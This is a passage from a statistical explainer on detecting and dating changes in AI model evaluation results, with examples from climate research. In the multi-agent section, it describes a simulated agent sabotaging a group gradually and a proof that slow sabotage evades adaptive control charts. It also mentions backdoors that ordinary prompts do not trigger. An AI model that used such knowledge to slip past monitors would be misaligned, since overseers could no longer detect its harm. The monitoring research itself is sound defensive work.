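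Richter and colleagues further trained the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, saving ten altered checkpoints of each. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts per test, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it detected more distant ones with fewer prompts. The false positive rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model.

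The tolerance is harder to set. One value, 0.0038, was how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. At low tolerances, the test always detected five versions of Llama 3 that had received further training on unrelated tasks, but it detected them less often as the tolerance approached each version's true distance from the original. For one version, it raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs, which is above the 5% limit but could be luck. In a translation experiment, where the tolerance allowed for a change of prompting style, about 100 samples were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator.

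The test compares two models on a stream of prompts, but it does not date a change. Once the provider has withdrawn the old version, a team that watches an alias can't run the test as described and would need a large supply of the old model's answers stored in advance. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts do not trigger.

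### Watching free text for an unknown change

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, drop the second model and the fixed score. Each day the bettor looks at past data, guesses what may have changed, and proposes a function f that should be higher after the change. The profit rate is the value of f on the new item minus its average over a calibration set of m items collected beforehand:

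M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ × [f(X_t) − the calibration average of f])

Here λ is the share of wealth at stake. This would be an exact e-detector if it used the true average instead of the calibration average. Because it uses an estimate, the proof holds only in the limit as m grows, and it requires independent observations and functions chosen without looking at the calibration set. In experiments, m = 30 was enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate.

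Some of their bettors use numerical representations of text or images, and another uses a language model to propose yes/no questions. One test used a stream of restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model bettor soon arrived at a question about the restaurant's atmosphere, and it detected the change faster than every other method except a benchmark that was given the answer. For bird photographs, a combination of two bettors was fastest.

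The most realistic test used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and the doctors' edits to them, from 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive bettors detected the update much sooner than tests with a fixed measure. The numerical representations were faster than the language model's questions this time, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful because they showed that doctors now spent less effort restructuring notes and cutting irrelevant content. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a question may describe something that merely accompanies the real cause.

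### 135 alarms in 135 runs

A betting test's guarantee holds only if the bets are fair. Han and Qu (2026) tested this assumption in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, using a system that forecasts electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. A small filter corrects the forecasts as real values arrive, and a betting test checks the filter's errors for drift.

Their test needs no baseline distribution. It ranks each new error among the previous 250 and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, where a low p means an unusually large error. One of its bets multiplies wealth by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.71 for p = 0.5. The bet is fair if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, because each new error is then equally likely to take any rank.

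With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each, because the errors were not exchangeable. The same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores, which rules out a software fault. Each forecast covers 96 steps and a new one is made at every step, so neighbouring errors share 95 of their 96 target values, and a large error is likely to follow another large one. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) proves that this overlap alone can destroy exchangeability even when the forecasting model is correct, and also reports alarms when nothing is learning.

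Some of the 135 runs may have contained real changes, since traffic and weather can change over thousands of steps. But the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. Switching to e-detectors did not help, as they also raised alarms in all 135 runs. In one weather series, the automatic response to the alarms made the largest error about twelve times worse.

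A team can cause the same failure by charting a seven-day rolling pass rate, since neighbouring values share six of their seven days. Using the separate daily results avoids the overlap, but those results may still be autocorrelated. After a bad day, the chance of a pass may stay below 58% for a while, and the bettor can then profit from an unchanged model. Setting the assumed baseline a few points lower can make the bets safe again, but the monitor will then miss small falls. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also publish how often the monitor raises an alarm on clean data.

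### When the model is supposed to change

An agent that stores memories or learns from other agents has no fixed baseline to estimate. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that questioned each other about 50 facts, ten of which changed from time to time. They reduced all the agents' answers at each step to one number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

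With limits calculated from steps 100 to 300 and then fixed, the chart soon gave repeated alarms, although the agents were only keeping up with changing facts. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps removed most of these alarms but also made gradual sabotage harder to detect. One agent began to answer with a meaningless phrase, eventually 75% of the time. The chart showed this change clearly when it happened over 10 steps. When it happened over 800 steps, the limits moved along with the group and the series stayed mostly inside them, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

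The same arithmetic applies to a pass rate. Suppose it falls by 0.05 points a day, or 18 points in a year, and the team uses the average of the last 30 days as its baseline. That average is about 15 days behind, so the measured shortfall is never much more than 0.8 points, a ninth of a daily standard error. Helm and colleagues prove that for any adaptive chart of their kind, a patient enough saboteur can move the group a long way without raising an alarm, up to a limit that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage. A team that runs a pinned snapshot has no learning to allow for, so it can avoid this choice by keeping its original baseline.

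## How are past breaks found in a finished record?

Suppose the team has logged 100 days of results from its 50-task exam and wants to use an offline test to find out whether and when the pass rate stepped to a new level.

### Searching for one break

To test one candidate date, the team compares the average of the first k days with the average of the remaining n − k. It divides the difference by its standard error:

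D_k = (average up to day k − average after day k) / (σ × √(1/k + 1/(n − k)))

Here σ is the standard error of a single day, which is 7 points in the running example. If nothing has changed, D_k at any one date has a 5% chance of lying outside ±1.96.

A search calculates D_k for all 99 possible dates and keeps the largest, ignoring the sign. Neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so this amounts to far fewer than 99 independent tests, but a large value is still much more likely to occur by chance than in a test of a single date. In an unchanged 100-day record, the largest D_k exceeds 1.96 roughly half the time. Raising the threshold to about 3 brings the false alarm rate back down to 5%.

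Many textbooks use a different version, which they also call CUSUM. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, define it as

C_k = (sum of the first k results) − k × (average of the whole record)

and divide by σ√n. Unlike the sequential CUSUM, this sum has no reset and needs no baseline. It starts at zero and must return to zero on the last day, because deviations from a record's own average always cancel. If the model has not changed and the record is long, the scaled sum behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path fixed at zero at both ends. The chance that such a path ever gets further than x from zero is

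2 × (e^(−2x²) − e^(−8x²) + e^(−18x²) − …)

If a long record contains no break, the scaled sum's greatest distance from zero approximately follows the Kolmogorov distribution, which gives it a 5% chance of exceeding 1.36. The test therefore reports a break if the sum goes beyond ±1.36, and dates the break to the day the sum was furthest from zero.

### Two tests from climate research

Climate scientists search for breaks because moving a weather station or replacing its thermometer can shift the readings. One of their usual tools is the standard normal homogeneity test (SNHT), which Hans Alexandersson published in 1986. It rescales the whole record to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then calculates for each date

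T_k = k × (average up to day k)² + (n − k) × (average after day k)²

This is D_k squared, with σ estimated from the record. The 5% critical value for 100 results is about 9.1, which corresponds to a D_k of just over 3.

Pettitt's test, from 1979, uses the ranks of the scores rather than their sizes. For each day k, it compares each day up to and including k with each later day. U_k is the number of pairs in which the earlier day scored higher minus the number in which the later day did. If K is the largest U_k, ignoring signs, the probability of a value at least that large arising by chance in a record of n days is about 2 × exp(−6K²/(n³ + n²)). A very low score counts the same as one just below the rest, so the test is useful when occasional outages spoil a day's results.

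All these tests are weak near the ends of a record, where one of the two averages rests on only a few days. The table gives the smallest measured difference that counts as a break at the 5% level in the running example:

| Days before and after | Date known in advance | SNHT | CUSUM form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 80 and 20 | 3.4 points | 5.3 points | 5.9 points |
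| 90 and 10 | 4.6 points | 7.0 points | 10.6 points |

The CUSUM form is least sensitive near the ends of the record because the scaled sum equals D_k × √(k(n − k))/n. This factor is 0.5 in the middle of the record but only 0.3 when ten of the 100 days lie on one side of the split. SNHT can detect a much smaller difference when the break is late, so the claim in *Scalable Multiple Changepoint Detection for Functional Data Sequences* (2020) that the CUSUM test is uniformly most powerful for a single change can't be right for late breaks.

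Like the CUSUM form, Pettitt's test can miss a break near either end of the record. With 100 days, K must reach about 788 for the test to report a break. Even if the last eight days are all worse than every earlier day, U_k at the break is only 8 × 92 = 736. SNHT tends to report false breaks near the ends. Roughly four in ten of its false breaks fall within ten days of either end, although only a fifth of the possible dates do.

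Dai and She (2021), in *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series*, attribute the loss of power to the unequal amounts of data on the two sides of the candidate date. They leave out results far from that date, which improves a family of CUSUM tests that avoid estimating the noise directly. A team that suspects a change last week still has only a few days of data after it, so it needs a sequential test or more data.

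### Published dates and searched dates

If the provider publishes the date of an update, the team can test only that date, with a threshold of 1.96. Suppose an update halfway through the 100 days lowers the pass rate by 4 points. The test at the known date detects the fall 82% of the time, compared with about 70% for a search with the CUSUM form and a little over half for a search with SNHT. If the changelog lists five updates in that period, the team can test all five dates with a threshold of 2.58, which is still lower than the threshold for a full search.

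A known date does not remove the need for a test. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) points out that even when researchers know when a station changed, they may still question whether the change shifted the readings. In the same way, a release note says that the model changed but not that this metric did. (A gradual decline would also make the averages before and after the release differ.)

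When a change is unannounced, the team has to search for its date, and picking a date from a graph counts as searching. Suppose the team plots 100 days of results, notices that they look worse after day 63, and runs an ordinary test comparing the days before and after. The team chose that date because the difference there looked large. If it always picks the most striking date, it will find a "significant" change in about half of all records where nothing changed. A date taken from users' complaints has the same problem if the users were reacting to the same run of bad results.

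Economists usually test for a break at a known date with the Chow test, from 1960. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, explains that the test's ordinary critical values apply only when the date comes from outside the series. When many series break together, he proposes estimating the date from all the other series and then testing the remaining one at that date. A team with a single evaluation could try something similar by using half of its tasks to find the date and the other half to test it. The test then uses fewer results, and it is valid only if the two halves have independent noise. A server fault that lowers every score on the same nights would violate that condition because it affects both halves.

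### More than one break

A year of results may span several updates. The oldest approach, binary segmentation, searches the whole record for one break, splits the record there, and then searches each part in the same way until it finds no more breaks. It is fast, but Grantham and colleagues note that it cannot correct an early mistake, and it can stop too soon when two breaks cancel each other out.

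Suppose a bad update lowers the pass rate from 58% to 51% on day 41 of a 100-day record, and the provider withdraws it 20 days later. A single split after day 40 compares an average of 58% before with 55.7% after, because 40 of the 60 later days are good. That difference is typically only 1.6 standard errors, so the search usually stops there without finding either change, even though the 20 bad days differ from the other 80 by four standard errors.

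Lecture notes from the University of Washington include a real example based on the gap between forward and current exchange rates. The test statistic was 0.54 for one break, far from significant, but 14.65 for two breaks, highly significant. A procedure that added breaks one at a time stopped at zero, while a criterion that compared whole sets of breaks gave five.

An exact search avoids this problem by comparing every possible set of breaks. It minimises

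(total misfit of all segments) + β × (number of breaks)

The misfit of a segment is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's average, divided by σ². The penalty β is needed because every extra break reduces the total misfit, even when the break only fits noise.

A 100-day record has 2^99 possible sets of breaks, but the search doesn't have to try them one by one. Let F(s) be the lowest total for the first s days, starting from F(0) = −β. If the last segment begins just after day t, the days before it must themselves have the best possible segmentation, so

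F(s) = the minimum, over t < s, of F(t) + misfit(t + 1 to s) + β

Working forward one day at a time takes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 days. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, sped this up with a method called PELT. At each day s, PELT permanently drops any earlier date t for which F(t) + misfit(t + 1 to s) is at least F(s), because a last break at s will then always be at least as good as one at t. If breaks keep occurring at a steady rate, computing time grows only in proportion to the record's length.

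Killick and colleagues applied both methods to hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, looking for changes in variability. PELT found 17 breaks, while binary segmentation found six, none of them between 2008 and 2012. The 17 breaks separate stormy winters from calmer summers, so the best-fitting steps describe a yearly cycle. In their simulations with a small, fixed number of breaks, the two methods were almost equally accurate. For a record with two or three updates, the main reason to use exact search is that binary segmentation can miss breaks that cancel each other out.

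*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) treats the problem as a regression. A team could include the share of hard tasks as an explanatory variable, keep its effect constant, and allow breaks only in the level of the pass rate. The method also allows for correlated noise. It first tests whether there are any breaks, allowing for several at once, then whether each additional break improves the fit enough. The user must set a minimum segment length, often between 5% and 15% of the record. At 15%, the method can't isolate any period shorter than 15 days in a 100-day record.

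### How many breaks to keep

The penalty determines how many breaks the method keeps. The most common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which sets β = p × log n, where p is the number of parameters each break adds. People disagree about how to count them. In their paper on the *tidychangepoint* software package, Baumer and Suárez Sierra (2025) count only the new level, so p = 1, while the Washington notes also count the date, so p = 2.

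The choice of p has a large effect on false alarms. With 100 days and p = 1, a single break is kept if D_k exceeds √4.6, or about 2.1, and a search for one break will find one in about 40% of records where nothing changed. With p = 2, the threshold rises to √9.2, or about 3.0, and the false alarm rate falls to about 6%.

Other penalties also depend on where the breaks are. The modified BIC (MBIC) adds 3 × log n for each break and log(segment length/n) for every segment. Minimum description length (MDL) treats the problem as data compression and chooses the set of breaks that gives the shortest complete description of the record. Each segment's level adds half the logarithm of the segment's length to the description, because an average of more results is more precise and needs more decimal places. The number of breaks and their dates also add to the description. In the version that Baumer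 and Suárez Sierra use, a later date adds more than an earlier one, so reversing a record in time can change which breaks are chosen.

Here are twelve invented weekly pass rates, in per cent:

55, 61, 59, 55, 62, 56, 56, 60, 52, 57, 53, 56

A weekly average of seven days has a variance of 7²/7 = 7. The best single break comes after week 8, where the average falls from 58% to 54.5%. The totals are:

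| | Misfit | BIC, p = 1 | BIC, p = 2 | MBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 15.10 | 15.10 | 15.10 | 15.10 |
| Break after week 8 | 10.43 | 12.91 | 15.40 | 16.38 |

Each criterion selects the option with the lowest total, so BIC with p = 1 keeps the break, while BIC with p = 2 and MBIC reject it. Adding more breaks does not lower any of the totals. The break reduces the misfit by 4.67, which corresponds to a D_k of 2.16. If a changelog recorded an update at the end of week 8, the test at a known date would give a p-value of 3%. Without such a record, about one in five unchanged twelve-week series would contain a difference this large at some point.

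Baumer and Suárez Sierra show the same thing with real data, the yearly difference in batting between baseball's two major leagues. In 1973 only the American League began letting a specialist hitter bat in place of the pitcher, so the data should have a break that year. PELT, with a model in which both the average and the variance can change, found breaks at 1976 and 2011 under the MBIC penalty, and also at 1939 and 1942 under BIC. A different search, with an MDL penalty and a model in which only the average changes, found 11 breaks, including one at 1973. For temperatures in central England since 1659, eight combinations of model and penalty gave between three and nine breaks. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), which also analyses the English temperatures, warns that small changes in assumptions can change the result.

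Reporting how the breaks change with the penalty is therefore better than reporting the result for a single penalty. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. A break that remains when β is tripled deserves more confidence than one that disappears after a small increase, as in the twelve-week series.

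### How precisely a break can be dated

The estimated date is the one that gives the lowest misfit, and it can be far from the true date. Placing the break w days too late assigns those w days to the wrong level. This raises the misfit by w × (step/σ)² on average, but chance changes it by about 2√w × (step/σ) in either direction. The two amounts are equal when w = 4 × (σ/step)², so dates within that distance of the true break are hard to rule out.

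This is why the width of the interval scales with the square of the noise divided by the step. Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, worked out the distribution of the error for small steps in long records. The 95% interval is approximately

estimated date ± 11 × (σ/step)²

Bai's 2010 paper confirms the constant by simulation and gives 7 for a 90% interval and 20 for 99%. The table applies the formula to the running example and to the fixed task set from earlier, whose nightly standard error was 3.2 points:

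| Size of step | Standard error of 7 points | Standard error of 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | ± 135 days | ± 28 days |
| 4 points | ± 34 days | ± 7 days |
| 7 points | ± 11 days | ± 2 days |
| 14 points | ± 3 days | ± less than a day |

A 4-point step in the running example can therefore be dated only to within about a month either way. If the provider released two updates three weeks apart, the pass rate alone will usually not show which one was responsible. Waiting longer barely helps, because results from months later add little information about whether a particular day fell before or after the break. Running four times as many tasks each day cuts the interval to a quarter of its width. Autocorrelation widens the interval. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, the long-run variance triples, and the interval for a 4-point step grows to more than three months either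 way.

Even these intervals are often too narrow. Shimizu (2022), in *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break*, simulated a step in the middle of the record that was half as large as the noise, slightly smaller than the 4-point step here. Bai's 95% interval contained the true date 78% of the time with 100 results, 87% with 250 and 93% with 500. One likely reason is that the search picks a date where the difference is large, so it tends to overestimate the step, which makes the interval too narrow. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018) also found that Bai's interval contains the true date too rarely when the break is small. With strongly correlated noise, it contained the true date less than 90% of the time even for moderate breaks.

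A more reliable method keeps every date that fits almost as well as the best one. With the misfit measured as above, a 95% set contains all dates within about 7.4 of the lowest value. In Shimizu's simulation with 100 results, such a set contained the true date 96% of the time, but it covered 59 days on average. For a step as large as the noise, the set again contained the true date 96% of the time and covered only 18 days, while Bai's interval covered 25 days and contained the true date 91% of the time. In the twelve-week series, the best break lowers the misfit by only 4.67, which is less than 7.4, so all eleven possible dates stay in the set and the results can't show when the break happened, if there was one.

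Several evaluations of the same model can date a break much more precisely than one. Bai simulated sets of 100-day series that all broke on the same day, with steps of random size, none larger than the noise. With one series, the median 95% interval was 39 days long and contained the true date only 72% of the time. With ten series, it was 7 days long and contained the true date 93% of the time. This assumes that the noise in each series is independent, so ten evaluations run on the same overloaded server will give a less precise date.

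## Can a single break be told apart from gradual drift?

A CUSUM alarm does not show whether the pass rate fell overnight or gradually over two months, because the test adds up shortfalls and both kinds of change produce them. A team can sometimes tell the two apart afterwards from the complete record, but this takes about four times as much data as detecting the change.

### One alarm, two kinds of change

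Suppose one model's pass rate drops from 58% to 51% overnight, and another's loses the same 7 points in equal amounts over 60 days. The team runs the usual CUSUM on each, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. An approximate calculation gives these averages:

| | Overnight step | 60-day decline |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the change to the alarm | 10 days | about 42 days |
| True pass rate at the alarm | 51% | about 53% |
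| Estimated start, from when the sum was last zero | within a few days of the step | around day 30 |

For the first 30 days of the decline, the true pass rate is still above 54.5%, so the sum tends to fall. It tends to climb only after that. The usual dating rule therefore places the change at about the middle of the decline, although no distinct change happened then.

The shape of the sum's climb doesn't help much either. After a step, the sum gains 0.5 a day on average, while during a gradual decline it gains little at first and more later. But random variation also moves the sum by about 1 a day, which hides this difference over the week or two before an alarm. The GLR and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures also test for a step, so their alarms are just as ambiguous.

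### How much of a step a straight line explains

Once the record is complete, the team can test whether a step fits it better than a steady decline. Suppose the level drops by Δ halfway through n days. The level is Δ/2 above the record's average in the first half and Δ/2 below it in the second, so the step creates a variance of Δ²/4.

Now fit the best straight line to that step. Let x run from −1/2 on the first day to 1/2 on the last. The slope of the line is the covariance of the level with x, divided by the variance of x:

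slope = (−Δ/8) / (1/12) = −1.5Δ

If a metric drops by Δ halfway through the record, the best-fitting straight line falls by 1.5Δ over the whole record. The line's variance is (1.5Δ)²/12, or 0.1875Δ², which is three quarters of the step's variance of Δ²/4. Only the remaining quarter, Δ²/16, can distinguish the step from a steady decline.

To detect a step at a known date with 80% power, the team needs a signal of 2.8 standard errors, as before. The signal is √(n × Δ²/4)/σ, so

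n = 31.4 × (σ/Δ)²

To tell a step from steady drift, the team fits a step and a straight line together and tests whether the step still improves the fit. The signal is then √(n × Δ²/16)/σ, so n must be four times as large as it is for detecting a step alone. In the running example, a 4-point step takes about 96 days to detect and about 385 days to distinguish from a line. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days triples both figures.

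A step away from the middle of the record can be easier to tell from gradual drift than one in the middle. If the step comes after a fraction p of the record, a fitted straight line explains 3p(1 − p) of its variance, which is only 48% for a step one fifth of the way from either end. Such a step takes longer to detect than one in the middle, about 150 days in total, but less time to distinguish from a line, about 290 days.

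A decline that lasts for only part of the record is harder to rule out. Suppose the level slides by Δ over w days and is flat before and after. The slide and a step at its midpoint differ only during those w days, and their squared differences add up to wΔ²/12. For this to give a signal of 2.8 standard errors, w must be at least 94 × (σ/Δ)². The table also includes the fixed task set from earlier, whose nightly standard error was 3.2 points:

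| Size of fall | Standard error | Days to detect a step | Days to tell it from a line | Shortest slide that can be told from a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 7 points | 96 | 385 | 288 days |
| 7 points | 7 points | 31 | 126 | 94 days |
| 4 points | 3.2 points | 20 | 80 | 60 days |
| 7 points | 3.2 points | 7 | 26 | 20 days |

In the running example, a 7-point fall spread over three weeks therefore looks much like an overnight fall. A longer record barely helps to tell them apart, just as it barely helps to date a break. Running more tasks each night would help, but only if the team is already doing so when the fall happens.

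### Why a search for steps finds a staircase

If the team searches only for breaks, it will find them in a smooth trend too. Suppose the pass rate falls steadily by one point a month, or 12 points over 360 days. The averages of the two halves differ by 6 points, which is about eight standard errors, so a search for a single break will almost certainly report one.

Allowing more breaks makes the result look more detailed. Leaving chance aside, a steady fall of D points fitted with m equal steps has a misfit of nD²/(12σ²m²), which is 88 for one flat level, 22 for two levels, 9.8 for three and 5.5 for four. With the lighter BIC penalty of 5.9 per break, the sum of misfit and penalty is lowest for three levels. The search therefore returns two falls of 4 points, one after four months and one after eight. If the decline continues at the same rate for a second year, the best number of breaks rises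 to five. A straight line fits either record perfectly with a single slope and no break dates.

A penalty for extra breaks does not reliably prevent this. *Changepoint Detection* simulated 500 temperature series with the slow warming trend and natural variability of central England since 1772, then used BIC to choose between a model with trends and one with flat steps for each series. The model with trends was correct, but BIC selected it only 18% of the time. The trend was weak compared with the yearly noise, so a few steps approximated it well.

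### Series that wander without a break

A series with no step and no steady trend can still look as if it has breaks. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each day's level is the previous day's plus a small random move. Suppose a provider's many tiny server changes move the true pass rate up or down by about half a point each day. After 100 days the level is typically 5 points from its start, even though the daily moves were all about the same size.

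The averages of the first and second 50 days then typically differ by 2.9 points from the wandering alone. A test that assumes independent noise puts the typical difference at only 1.4 points. Even when it checks only a midpoint fixed in advance, this test reports a break in about 39% of such records, instead of 5%. With 400 days, the figure rises to about 81%. Collecting more data makes the mistake more likely, because the level wanders further while the test's standard error keeps shrinking. The level did move in these records, so the team is right to suspect a change, but there is no single event to find.

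Long memory is a less extreme kind of dependence, in which correlation fades very slowly. In the simple model used earlier, if results on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, results ten days apart have a correlation of only 0.001. In a typical long-memory model, the correlation might be 0.43 between neighbouring days, 0.17 between days ten apart and 0.07 between days a hundred apart. The series can then stay above or below its average for months. Quadrupling the length of the record reduces the standard error of its average by only about a quarter, instead of by half.

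Beaulieu and Killick (2018), in *Distinguishing Trends and Shifts from Memory in Climate Data*, argue that a method must be flexible enough to separate trends and shifts from this kind of memory. Separating them takes a long record. Beaulieu, Killick and colleagues (2020), in *Considering long-memory when testing for changepoints in surface temperature*, simulated series of different lengths to find how many observations are needed to tell long memory from breaks. They then found that long memory is common in sea surface temperatures in some parts of the oceans. A few months of nightly pass rates would seldom be enough to rule out long memory.

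### Fitting the rival explanations together

Since a test for steps can react to all of these patterns, the usual remedy is to fit several models to the same record and compare them:

- flat levels separated by steps
- one straight line
- straight lines whose level or slope changes at a break
- no trend and no break, only autocorrelated noise

Each model gets a score such as BIC. If ΔBIC is how far a model's score lies above the best one, its weight is exp(−ΔBIC/2). Dividing each weight by the total gives the models' probabilities, assuming that all were equally likely beforehand and that one of them is close to the truth. (A record with a regular cycle needs a further model, which the next section describes.)

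*Good practices and common pitfalls in climate time series changepoint techniques*, a 2023 review by Robert Lund, Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues, warns that allowing for a trend or for correlation can drastically alter which breaks a method finds. Several of the same researchers wrote *Changepoint Detection*, which shows how large this effect is in the yearly temperatures of central England from 1659 to 2020:

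| Model | Breaks found |
|---|---|
| Lines that can change in level and slope | 1700, 1739 and 1988 |
| Lines that keep one slope but can jump | 1988 |
| Lines that must join up | 1973 |
| Flat steps only | seven, including 1989 |
| Long memory | none, by assumption |

Most of the models show a change in the late 1980s. The steps-only model also has breaks in 1740 and 1741, on either side of a single cold year, and its last three levels are successively higher. When the researchers dropped the less reliable data from before 1772, the joined-lines model had no break, while the other models with trends still had one between 1987 and 1990.

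The comparison gave a 64% probability to the model with independent noise and lines that can change in level and slope. Joined lines came second with 12%, and the two long-memory models had 8% between them. But the researchers left out the steps-only model, which had the lowest BIC score, 648.2 against 650.7 for the top-ranked model. By the formula above, including it would have given it about 70% and cut the top-ranked model's probability to about 19%. They had good reasons to leave it out, since England has clearly warmed and their simulation had shown that BIC favours steps over weak trends. The model with trends also scored better on MDL, their other criterion. Still, the probabilities depended on the researchers' judgment about which models were plausible.

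A comparison of models is also limited by how much information the record contains. In the running example, if a 4-point step occurs halfway through 100 days, a step fits better than a line by only about 2 units of misfit on average. Even if the team knows the date of the step, that gives odds of less than 3 to 1 in favour of a step.

When the scores alone can't distinguish a break from gradual drift, knowing the cause can sometimes settle the question. Joined lines suit a quantity that can't jump, such as a planet's average temperature. A provider can replace a model overnight, so a jump in a pass rate is always possible. If the model is fixed and its tasks depend on recent events, its pass rate should decline gradually as its knowledge gets older.

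### Has global warming accelerated?

Climate scientists face a related problem, detecting a change in slope. Global temperature has risen by roughly 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, and for the past few years they have argued over whether the rise has sped up and, if so, whether it did so at a particular date.

Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted joined and unjoined line segments to four temperature records up to 2023, allowing for autocorrelation. They found one change of slope around 1970 (1963 with the unjoined segments) and none later. In one record, the best date for a second change was 2012, when the slope rose by 53%, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. With only 11 years of data after that change, the slope would have had to double to be statistically significant. When they assumed independent noise, they found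 further breaks after 1970 with the same kind of model, including an acceleration in 2012. They call these breaks spurious because the residuals were strongly autocorrelated.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, repeated the test with data for 2024 and also found no significant change in the raw records. They then estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño (an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. In all five adjusted datasets, they found a change of slope in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence. A smooth curve with constant acceleration also fitted significantly better than a straight line.

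Foster and Rahmstorf point out that these two models "cannot both be right". In four of the five datasets, the model with a break gives a current warming rate of 0.34°C to 0.36°C per decade, while the smooth curve gives 0.25°C to 0.27°C. Both tests reject a constant rate, but that does not confirm either model. Foster and Rahmstorf think the model with a break describes the recent rate better, because it agrees more closely with straight lines fitted to successive ten-year periods.

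Separating a change of slope from a smooth curve is harder than separating a step from a line. If the slope changes halfway through a record, a smooth curve explains 15/16 of the departure from a straight line, by the calculation used above. To tell the two apart, researchers need 16 times as many results over the same period as they need to detect that the slope changed, or a record about two and a half times as long. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that a break test on a smoothly accelerating trend will eventually reject "no break" and report a date, even though nothing happened on that date.

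The main objection to Foster and Rahmstorf's result is that they did not account for the uncertainty in adjusting the data for factors such as El Niño. Lund, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, made this criticism to Live Science in *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* (2026). Lenssen (2026) makes it too in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, but considers their methods generally sound. Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, criticised their handling of autocorrelation and applied a different method to the same adjusted data. He still found a change around 2013–2014, after which the rate of warming doubled. His test addresses the objection about autocorrelation but not the one about the adjustment, since it used the same adjusted data.

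Vera-Valdés estimated the effects of El Niño and the sun together with the trend in one model, so his uncertainty for the trend includes the uncertainty in how strongly the other two affect temperature. He tested for a curve in the trend instead of a break, and corrected for repeating the test as each month's data arrived. Acceleration became detectable in three of the five datasets, in windows ending between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Without the correction, it would have seemed detectable six to seven and a half years earlier. Without El Niño and the sun in the model, none of the 2,160 corrected tests detected acceleration. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) also finds a recent acceleration with methods that do not assume a break.

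In *How not to detect warming acceleration* (October 2026), Hausfather ran Foster and Rahmstorf's test on raw data through 2025. For the average of six datasets, the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it fell below 0.001 when he included El Niño, volcanoes and the sun in the same model. He thinks warming has sped up, but he criticised another 2026 paper for choosing the year with the largest contrast and then testing it as if it had been known in advance. When he applied this procedure to 5,000 simulated records with steady warming, it found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them.

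The evidence that the rate has risen is therefore now borderline in the raw data, but strong once researchers adjust for known natural causes of variation. The evidence that it changed at a particular date is much weaker. A team that logs server load or task difficulty can likewise adjust for these factors to reduce the noise in its pass rate, provided it estimates their effects together with the change it is looking for.

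### Breaks in the pace of AI progress

Analysts ask a similar question about AI capabilities, but each point in their series is a new model rather than another day's measurement of the same one. A break in such a series means that capabilities have started to improve faster from one model to the next. The series may have only a few points a year, at irregular intervals.

The research group Epoch AI compared eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), including one straight line, two separate lines, a line with one break at a fitted date, and several smoothly accelerating curves. It judged them by how well they predicted later results:

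1. Fit every curve to the earliest models only, starting with at least four or five points.
2. Predict the scores of the models released in the next six months, and record the error.
3. Add one more model to the data and repeat.

This method penalises a curve that bends to fit chance variation, because such a curve will predict later scores badly. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all others. The reasoning models' line had a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep as the other. The break is therefore between two kinds of system that overlap in time, not between two periods.

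Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single point, or a small block of points, would change which curve ranked first. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data establish the acceleration but not its exact form. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. That series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break.

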